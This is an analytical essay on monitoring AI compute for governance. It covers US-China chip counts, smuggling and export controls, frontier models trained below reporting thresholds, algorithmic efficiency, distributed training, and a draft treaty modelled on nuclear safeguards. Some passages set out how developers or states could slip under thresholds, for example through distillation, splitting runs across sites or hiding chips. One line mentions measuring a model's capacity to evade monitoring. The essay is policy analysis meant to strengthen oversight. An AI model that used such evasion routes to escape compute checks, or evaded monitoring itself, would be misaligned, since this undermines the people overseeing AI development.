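The market researcher IDC expected China to reach 1,037 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that China had around two million at that time. The official count may leave out some private or smuggled chips, or Epoch AI's figure may be too high. Outsiders cannot settle this from a national total, because it does not list the sites that officials counted.

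Some local records are detailed. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved data centres that planned to use restricted Nvidia chips, and that Bloomberg counted 39 new sites, mostly in those two regions, that planned to use more than 115,000 such chips in total. These plans do not prove that the owners got the chips, but they suggest why Beijing might not want to share its records with Washington, which could use them to find the smugglers and cut off supply.

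ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without something like a requirement for sellers to identify their customers. The article expresses hope that American officials have a credible secret estimate. They may well have one, but secret intelligence would not help an international body that had to show its evidence to China.

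### Why Beijing distrusts chip tracking

China may see location checks on chips as espionage, even though Washington regards them as a precaution against smuggling. In July 2025, two months after Senator Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia designed to comply with American export rules. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors.

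The Chinese objection has some force even if Nvidia was telling the truth. A buyer cannot easily check everything a chip's built-in software does, and a future American law could require Nvidia to update it. Regular location reports from chips sold lawfully to China would also show a foreign company where Chinese AI sites are. The American side can fairly answer that without checks it must either trust resellers or refuse to sell. Joint checks by the two countries would address more of the Chinese objection than a promise from Nvidia would.

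Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them. Those sites will not appear in Nvidia's sales records, though Chinese officials will presumably know which chips they contain.

Checking on suppliers inside China may also have become riskier. According to Sky News Arabia, several American departments warned in late 2026 that new Chinese regulations could endanger companies that try to verify their supply chains, and that China might stop some of their managers from leaving the country. China's commerce ministry replied that the regulations target no particular country and accused Washington of double standards. The dispute alone would make a private auditor hesitate to ask a Chinese factory about its chips.

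China is also building export controls. In October 2026 it proposed controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving computing clusters, as AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. Exporters must register in advance until the final list takes effect. Beijing will therefore learn more about Chinese AI technology going abroad, as Washington does about American chips, but neither system requires either government to share information with the other.

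### Export controls and the shared supply chain

The United States has used the narrow chip supply chain to deny chips to China, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls partly to the idea of compute governance. But a country that loses access has a reason to build its own factories, and once it makes its own chips, TSMC's and Nvidia's records cover a smaller share of the world's supply.

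There are signs that this is happening. NDTV reports that Beijing has avoided Nvidia's H200, which Washington now lets it buy under licence, to develop its own industry. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that there were few Chinese orders for the chip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to be used for training.

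Beijing made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal in 2015, seven years before the first broad American export controls on AI chips, so it would probably have built up Huawei and SMIC without them. The controls made the project more urgent and gave Chinese companies a reason to put up with inferior products.

Supporters of the controls reply that China still depends on foreign technology and will for years. Feith (2026) told the Senate Banking Committee in June that China's best chips were falling further behind, in large part because of the controls. CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in 2024 that money had never been the problem but bans on advanced chips were. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* calls the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented,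 and expects developers to prefer Western chips, when they can get them, for at least the next few years.

This is good evidence that the controls slow China down. It is much less reassuring about monitoring, because TSMC's records don't cover chips made elsewhere, however slow those chips are. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 36 days. Liang has said that American restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing for the same result. On that basis, equivalent work at Horinger would take between 10 and 20 weeks, which would delay Huawei but not stop it.

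Selling China more chips would improve the records, because Nvidia would know who had bought them, but it would also bring Chinese developers much closer to their American rivals. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. The sales would also depend on Beijing wanting the chips.

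Chipmaking machines are one part of the shared supply chain that China has not yet replaced. SMIC's purchases of foreign machines give outsiders some idea of how much it could produce. A complete ban on these sales would slow SMIC's expansion, but in time it would also remove that evidence.

### Pacing and the talks of 2026

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, then an agreement among democracies to limit the rate of progress, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments that takes "the challenges of verifying compliance" seriously. He also asked Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

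China's commerce ministry called Amodei's essay "further proof" that the United States was seeking technological hegemony, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, noted that Amodei accepts the need for China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. The two aims are compatible, since rivals have negotiated limits on weapons while competing to build better ones. But Amodei is asking China to accept checks on a technology in which the United States intends to stay ahead, and Beijing would want something in return.

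Washington has not accepted a slowdown either, so Beijing does not seem to be the only obstacle to mutual inspection. President Trump described calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). In November he said that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports.

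Trump and Xi Jinping nevertheless agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Officials first met for it in September, during trade negotiations in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. The White House promised another meeting by November. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

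In a November speech, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). None of the steps announced so far would let either government count the other's chips. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP that keeping disputes over chip exports in separate meetings might help the atmosphere, TAG24 reports. Separate meetings may be sensible diplomacy, but they also keep the officials who discuss AI risks from discussing hardware. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the incident channel but still wants Washington to maintain its export controls.

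Talks can be informative even without inspections. Former American officials argue that talks give Washington insight into China's progress and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). Because this argument is public, Chinese officials may answer questions more carefully.

When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. VOA reports that the agreement did not appear in any written statement. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. A limit on data centres would be easier to check, because inspectors can count chips but cannot watch every military decision. The two leaders are due to meet next in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

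## Frontier models trained below the reporting thresholds

Counting chips is a good way to oversee frontier AI only while frontier models need a great many of them. Anthropic published figures on 4 December 2026 that weaken this assumption. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, reported that most of its Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026). He added that outside estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

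Many of the models used "considerably less" than 10^26 operations, according to a passage quoted by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, a forum thread about the disclosure. The totals include both the first large run and the later stages of training, so they are not low because those stages were left out. Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's compute before. In a correction quoted by Willison (2025), the company told a writer in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. At the rental price used earlier, $30 million would buy about 8 × 10^24 operations.

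Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the forum thread, guesses that the largest ones, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26 operations and that several of the smaller Opus models used less. Even if he is right, a regulator who looked only at runs above that total would have missed models at the frontier when they came out.

### What the thresholds trigger

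The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against attackers (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it considers the model capable enough.

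Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and to protect whistleblowers. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, an earlier California bill that failed, would also have covered companies that supply computing power. Neither of the two enacted laws therefore requires a cloud company to confirm what a developer says about its training run.

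California's threshold does not cover most of the new Claude models, but the European one probably still does, unless "considerably less" than 10^26 means less than a tenth of it. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, outside the rules, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. He also said Anthropic had recommended a threshold of 10^25 since June. The company expects the change to affect it more than most rivals because it believes its training is more efficient.

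The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would apply to developers that meet that threshold and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

### Better algorithms

The compute needed for a given level of ability falls as researchers improve model designs, training methods and data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the reduction at about sixfold a year. For a result that takes 10^26 operations now:

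- after one year: 10^26 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25
- after two years: 10^26 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.8 × 10^24

The earlier example needed 32,000 H100s for 90 days. Two years later, about 900 H100s could produce the same result in the same time. They would draw just over one megawatt and cost about $11 million to rent. Satellite searches work fairly well for sites of about 10 megawatts or more, so they would probably miss this one.

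Lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations offsets only about 15 months of algorithmic progress, the time algorithms take to become ten times as efficient if they improve sixfold a year.

The rate itself is very uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for the same ability falls several times over each year, possibly tenfold or more, but warns that the estimates rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions. A forum post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, gives a much higher figure. The choice of rate makes an enormous difference after only two years:

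| Yearly reduction in compute | Operations needed after two years | H100s for a 90-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 4.6 MW |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10^24 | 900 | 1.1 MW |
| 10-fold | 10^24 | 320 | 0.4 MW |
| 60-fold | 2.8 × 10^22 | 9 | 11 kW |

The last row is hard to believe as a forecast for frontier models. One commenter on the post objects that the row includes models such as Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Matching such a model with less compute is easier than matching one that was trained efficiently.

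Some improvements also work better in large runs than in small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text, might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations but four times as efficient at 10^25. If many recent improvements behave like this, a developer with 900 chips would get less than the sixfold gain and would need a larger site than the table suggests.

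All of these figures are for a fixed level of ability. Companies with the most chips can use the same improvements to train better models, so their runs don't have to shrink. A regulator interested in the best models at any given time can keep watching those companies. Watching for a particular ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, is harder because more developers can afford to reach it each year.

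backslashN applies this worry to Plan A, a proposed international agreement under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances. The plan treats publication as safe because governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than the planners assumed, clusters too small for anyone to monitor could become dangerous sooner.

Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, and the improvements of 2026 made training three times as efficient, repeating it would still take 10^26. Both the original figure and the efficiency gain are partly guesswork. The argument is sound given those numbers, but another year of similar progress would bring the total well below 10^26.

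### Computing outside the training total

Total training compute used to describe a model fairly well because nearly all of it went into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Pretraining accounted for 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, according to an Epoch AI article written with contributors from Google DeepMind. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. They wrote that later adjustments usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and no more than about 14% in any large case they knew of.

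Developers have since put far more compute into reasoning training, in which a model practises solving problems and the developer's software rewards it for good answers. Epoch AI found that this compute was growing about tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pretraining. Reasoning training can also improve a model more per operation than pretraining does. OpenAI's o1 probably started from GPT-4o and needed less than 10% extra training compute, but it scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with GPT-4o's 48%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. Epoch AI expects that spending the same extra compute on pretraining would have made almost no difference.

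Similarly, in Kaplan's data, GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any later training. But they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's general index of ability, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have similar losses, but their scores rise from 130 to 140.

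A developer can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, called the teacher. This method is known as distillation, and regulators usually count only the small model's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the computing. A company might use 2 × 10^26 operations to train a teacher that it never releases, which is above both the European and Californian thresholds. It might then train the model it sells with 5 × 10^24 operations, which is below both.

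The first two governments to write these thresholds into rules counted computing differently. The EU's total includes computing used to generate artificial training data, but the 2023 American order left it out. For phi-4, a Microsoft model trained on an unusually large amount of such data, generating it took about a quarter of the pretraining computing budget.

Some improvements come after training, so they don't add to the total number of operations used in training. Epoch AI shows that OpenAI's o3 performs much better when it can use tools, and that Claude programs better inside software that gives it access to files and databases.

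### Training across several sites

Splitting a training run among several buildings doesn't change the total number of operations, so a threshold based on that total still applies. But each building can be smaller, which affects satellite searches and rules about single clusters.

The difficulty is communication. In the usual arrangement, groups of chips hold copies of the same model and process different text. After each step they exchange the changes they have calculated, so that the copies stay the same. Suppose that a model has 100 billion adjustable numbers, that each change takes two bytes, and that a link between two sites carries 10 gigabits per second:

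- 100 billion × 2 bytes = 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits
- 1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds for each exchange

If a training step takes 10 seconds and an exchange between sites takes 160, chips that exchange after every step will be idle most of the time. If each site takes 500 steps between exchanges, the chips will work for 5,000 seconds before each wait and be idle only about 3% of the time. The sites' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the developer needs a way to combine them without making the model much worse. Google DeepMind researchers tested one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Using eight groups of chips, it matched the results of ordinary training with 500 times less communication, although the models were tiny by frontier standards.

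Split across 36 sites, the run in the earlier example would need only about 900 chips at each. Spreading out would therefore shrink each building as much as waiting two years for better algorithms. But the developer would still have to buy or rent 32,000 chips, which would show up in sales records even if no satellite found the buildings. Better algorithms are a more serious problem for a monitor because they also reduce the total number of chips needed.

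### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler describe a compute threshold as an "initial filter" that officials can use to identify which models deserve attention. They argue that tests of those models, not compute alone, should then determine which precautions a developer must take. A developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, and a cloud company can confirm the figure without seeing the model.

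A compute threshold is also easier on small firms than most alternatives. If a law applied to any model with dangerous abilities, a start-up with a dozen employees would have to pay for tests just to find out whether the law covered it. Under a compute threshold, it could usually tell from its cloud bill. Revenue is just as easy to check, but a threshold based on revenue alone would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet.

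Heim and Koessler expected better algorithms to weaken the filter, perhaps gradually, which they give as a reason to lower a threshold over time. They also see reasons to raise it, since cheaper computing brings more small developers above the threshold and officials may learn that models of a certain size are harmless. Kaplan's disclosure makes lowering California's threshold the better choice for now, because at 10^26 it misses some of the models it was meant to cover.

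Anthropic's proposed size test would protect small firms from a lower threshold, but it would also exempt some developers that had caught up cheaply. At the rental price used earlier, $1 billion would rent about 20,000 H100s for a year, while the 900-chip run would cost about $11 million.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that companies agree on limits for pretraining loss rather than compute. Unlike a compute total, loss reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that loss had been falling about seven times faster at OpenAI since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) notes that progress on measures of ability did not speed up as much, and that researchers disagree about why.

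A limit on loss would also have stopped GPT-4.5 rather than o3, the more capable model. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss but scored 137 on Anthropic's index, against o3's 149. Faisal reports that Kaplan worries such a limit could push companies towards smaller pretrained models with more reasoning training, which might be less safe.

thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that comparing companies is also difficult, because they use different test data and divide text into different units. Microsoft managed a direct comparison only because it divides text the same way as OpenAI and had access to OpenAI's test data.

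Kaplan would rather combine three measures: the finished model's abilities, its capacity to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would check the results. Officials would learn more about the danger from this than from any count of operations. But it depends on access to the company, so it could not help them find a developer they didn't know about, while chip records might.

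### Reports that still work

Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers need the same chips to test new algorithms, serve customers, run AI agents and train their next model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, partly because OpenAI also needed its chips for these other uses. OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would probably have occupied about half of them for three months. Researchers had also found ways to improve a model with less compute than more pretraining would take.

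Kaplan's disclosure therefore weakens the case for reporting single training runs much more than the case for reporting a company's total computing capacity. The total includes the chips used for reasoning training, distillation and producing artificial data, so nobody has to decide which operations count. It also lets officials estimate the maximum number of agents the company can run. If 40,000 chips are available for agents and each chip can run five, the company can run 200,000 at once. Better software may let each chip run ten, so officials would need to update that calculation regularly.

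Such reports should cover the chips a developer uses, whoever owns them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) does this by counting rented chips in the total of the company using them, not the owner's. Officials would learn more if the reports also showed how developers divide their chips between training, experiments, research agents and customers. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. If so, a sudden shift of chips from customers to research agents could be a better warning than an unusually large training run.

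Production and sales records also remain useful, because they include every chip regardless of how many a model needs. But they would have to be much more accurate to catch small projects. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the world's stock at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026, most of it outside the frontier companies. An error of 0.1% would be about 20,000 chips, enough for about 22 of the 900-chip runs at once.

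Reporting rules that cover only very large clusters are the least effective. The 2023 American threshold of 10^20 operations per second was already too high to cover the 32,000-chip site, and 900 H100s would reach only 1–2% of it. Two rules with lower thresholds could cover a 900-chip site. The American limit on renting to Chinese companies is about 758 H100s, and European data centres must report from 500 kilowatts. But the American rule would apply only if the site served companies from the listed countries, and the European form has no question about AI chips. A third year of sixfold progress would reduce the run to about 150 chips, too few for either rule to apply.

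## Nuclear safeguards and a draft treaty to account for AI chips

If better algorithms let a few hundred chips do what once took 32,000, a treaty limiting AI training would have to account for almost every AI chip in the world. The nearest precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for uranium and plutonium by the kilogram. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) draws on the agency's work and several arms treaties to draft an agreement that would put most AI chips under inspection.

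### Balancing the books

The IAEA checks that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert material from civilian plants to make bombs. Each country declares where its nuclear material is and keeps accounts for every facility. Inspectors then compare the accounts with what they find:

- expected stock = opening stock + receipts − shipments
- missing material = expected stock − stock found

Suppose a store starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. It should hold 550 kg. If inspectors find 541 kg, 9 kg is unaccounted for, slightly more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for one bomb. The gap may be an innocent measurement error, since nobody can measure powders and liquids perfectly. But even small errors are serious at large plants, because a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year with an error of 1% could lose track of 80 kg.

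*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how inspectors check for stolen nuclear material. They make quick checks of many containers to find any that have been emptied. They also measure a random sample precisely, in case someone has taken a little from every container, which quick checks would miss. They visit at intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly somebody could turn the material into a weapon. Between visits, cameras and tamper-evident seals show whether anyone has touched material that the inspectors have already counted.

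Even false declarations are useful, because a detailed lie is hard to keep consistent. When North Korea first let inspectors in, they found that it had processed more plutonium than it had declared.

### What Iraq left out

Iraq came close to making a nuclear weapon even though it had accepted IAEA inspections. Its secret programme operated in buildings next to the ones it had declared, and the inspectors discovered it only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Their checks could show that Iraq's declarations about its known facilities were correct, but not that they were complete.

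The agreements of the time were not designed to find secret facilities. Baker reports several explanations: negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find them, thought that most countries could not build the whole chain of plants in secret, and doubted that governments would let inspectors go wherever they liked. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities under these agreements.

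After Iraq, the IAEA negotiated supplementary agreements called Additional Protocols. These let inspectors visit almost any location in a country and wipe surfaces to collect traces of nuclear material. More than half of the countries without nuclear weapons have adopted one. But inspectors still have to know where to look. The IAEA has investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities in four countries, and in all of them except Iraq it did so mainly because intelligence agencies tipped it off.

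No country is known to have tried to divert a bomb's worth of material from a facility under full IAEA safeguards. The record of the Additional Protocols is also good, but few countries have tested them. Iran, which denies wanting a bomb, is the only country suspected of pursuing a weapons programme while a protocol applied to it. Confirming that a country has no secret facilities is slow. In 2021, the IAEA was still trying to confirm this for 60 of the 132 countries with a protocol in force.

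### What carries over to chips

Uranium and AI chips both have civilian and dangerous uses, and inspectors of either have to deal with companies as well as governments and work close to valuable secrets. Baker, who did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI, concludes that the main difficulties of inspecting AI chips could be reduced to ones that nuclear inspectors have managed. This would require engineers to develop secure and affordable ways to check how chips have been used, and governments to set up a limited inspection system that they could expand later.

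Chips are in some ways easier to account for than nuclear material. Few companies can make them, whereas many countries have uranium. Each chip is also a single object with a serial number, so if chips are reported honestly, the totals should balance exactly.

Other parts of the nuclear system have no equivalent for AI chips. Centrifuges scatter particles that inspectors can collect by wiping surfaces with a cloth, but a chip leaves no such trace of what it computed. Nuclear inspectors have also never had to establish which program a computer was running. The number of chips needed to train a given model falls each year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not. A counting error that inspectors could safely ignore this year might therefore leave out enough chips to train a dangerous model in three years.

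### An account for chips

For chips, the calculation needs one more term, because owners scrap them:

expected chips = opening stock + deliveries − transfers out − chips destroyed

Suppose a country declares one million H100s, receives 300,000, sends 50,000 abroad and destroys 20,000. It should then have 1,230,000. If inspectors find 1,225,000, the gap is only 0.4%, but the 5,000 missing chips could perform 10^24 operations in about six days at the 40% efficiency assumed earlier.

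Inspectors would not have to look at every chip. They could pick serial numbers at random and ask the operators to produce those chips. If *M* chips are missing from a declared stock of *N*, the probability that a sample of *n* reveals nothing is about (1 − *M*/*N*)^*n*. For a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip:

*n* = ln(0.1) ÷ ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

With 20 million declared chips, the formula gives:

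| Missing chips | Sample needed | Checks a year, if repeated every 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 230 | 920 |
| 32,000 | 1,440 | 5,800 |
| 900 | 51,000 | 205,000 |

Finding 900 missing chips would take a lot of work but may not be impossible. Baker roughly estimates that IAEA inspectors already examine 140,000 items a year during full inventories and also check 25,000 seals.

The opening stock is harder to establish. If a company hides 10,000 chips before the first count, they are never recorded, and every later balance still adds up. The smuggled chips already in China are an obvious example, because their owners would have to admit to having them. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy such chips or offer their owners cheap electricity at monitored sites.

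### The unexplained million

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips but had not traced 4.5 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of these to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of one million unexplained chips is their own judgement of how many would still have no known owner after more research. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't tell an inspector which building it is in.

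Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they are probably H100-equivalents, because the total nearly matches Epoch AI's estimate of around 20 million H100-equivalents for May 2026. They also apply the 15% coverage of Epoch AI's first data-centre map to this total, and that figure was a share of computing power. The unit matters because Nvidia's B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million H100-equivalents would be only 440,000 B200s.

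The total itself is uncertain by more than the remainder. Epoch AI's smuggling study implies that the world already had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, five months before the estimate of 20 million. The difference is twice the unexplained million, and companies have bought many more chips since. Even a much smaller error would matter. An error of 1% in the 20.2 million would be 202,000 H100-equivalents:

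- 202,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.40 ≈ 8.0 × 10^19 FLOP/s
- 8.0 × 10^19 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds (90 days) ≈ 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP

That is six times California's threshold of 10^26. In about three and a half hours, the same chips would pass 10^24 operations, the level above which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Training at this speed would require connecting all the missing chips, which would be difficult if they were scattered among hundreds of owners.

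### Every cluster above 16 H100s

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at all mental tasks). They believe that building it with current knowledge could lead to human extinction, and that a halt may need to last for decades. Their draft has fifteen articles and sets these limits on training:

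| Size of the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10^24 | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement, above 10^23 | Prohibited |

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, including DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24. Under the draft, people could continue to use these models, but nobody could train new ones on that scale without a special exemption, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars. The draft also avoids the ambiguity about bit length in the 2023 American order by requiring developers to count either the operations they performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

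Countries would have to declare every "covered chip cluster", which is a set of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or share work over a network. Two standard eight-chip H100 servers would stay just within the limit, and a third in the same building would exceed it. A single server with eight of the newer B200s would also exceed it.

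Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. The number also follows from how long a cluster takes to reach the training limits. Scher and colleagues assume that chips work with 8-bit numbers at half their rated speed, about two and a half times as fast as in the earlier examples:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 operations | Time to 10^24 operations | Expected registration |
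|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Intelligence agencies probably already know about the largest sites. Officials would find smaller clusters of each size at about the time those clusters could complete a prohibited run. But this schedule conflicts with the agreement, which gives countries 120 days to find, list and consolidate every covered cluster. By the drafters' estimate, countries would miss that deadline by more than a year for the smallest clusters.

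A cheat could also stay below the limit by dividing 900 H100s among 57 rooms. If the chips worked together over the internet, they would legally count as one cluster, but somebody would have to discover the connection. The drafters included memory in the definition partly to make training across separate sites harder.

### Moving and watching the chips

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with inspectors inside. Owners of small clusters would have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each country would send an updated register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors had certified that they were destroyed.

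Inspectors would monitor new AI chips from the factory until the chips were installed in a declared cluster, and any factory where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. The agreement leaves the methods to an annex. One precedent Scher and colleagues cite is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet monitors lived beside each other's former missile factories and checked vehicles leaving them. The monitors only had to examine vehicles large enough to carry a missile, but an AI chip fits in a bag, so inspectors at a chip factory would have much more to search.

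Member countries could normally trade chips with each other, but trade in chipmaking machines would need approval from both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues are stricter about machines because chips last only a few years, while a country that built factories and then left the agreement could keep making chips. Taiwan's participation would be essential because TSMC is based there. Taiwan could take part without signing, as it does in nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA.

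Inspectors would check what the chips at declared sites were doing. They could monitor power and network use, ask operators to declare each job, and rerun some jobs to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training usually needs much faster connections than running a finished model. Limiting connection speed works less well for reasoning training, in which a model spends much of its time writing answers. Operators would have to switch off any chips whose activity inspectors could not determine.

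A Coalition Technical Body would run all this, under an Executive Council that would at first consist only of the United States and China. The head of the technical body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries agreed.

The agreement would also ban research that makes training more efficient. Scher and colleagues assume that the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall below two after two years to give the same protection. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025, it would have to fall below half of one H100, and inspectors would have to check home computers. The research ban is therefore necessary to keep the chip accounts useful, but it is harder to check than they are. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing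 researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations.

### Why hidden chips are the hardest part

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing such an agreement into three tasks: keeping declared chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as fewer chips are needed for a violation.

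If inspectors can't tell what a declared chip is doing, they can have it switched off, and if they can't track a factory's output, they can halt production. These remedies are expensive, but they work for small numbers of chips as well as large ones. Inspectors have no such remedy for chips they haven't found. Smaller sites are harder to find because they employ fewer people and leave fewer records, and below about 10,000 H100-equivalents they become hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

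Accounting for all new chips would also help with hidden ones, because the hidden stock could no longer grow and would shrink as chips failed. But better algorithms could more than offset that loss. If a country hid 10,000 H100s and a tenth of those remaining failed each year, it would have 8,100 after two years. If algorithms became nine times as efficient in that time, those chips could do work that would have taken about 73,000 H100s at the start.

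Progress on finding hidden sites may be harder than progress on the other tasks, so Koopmanschap and Barten do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on it. They also assume that each country enforces the rules honestly at home. They do not consider how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement, although each would most fear an undeclared project by the other's government.

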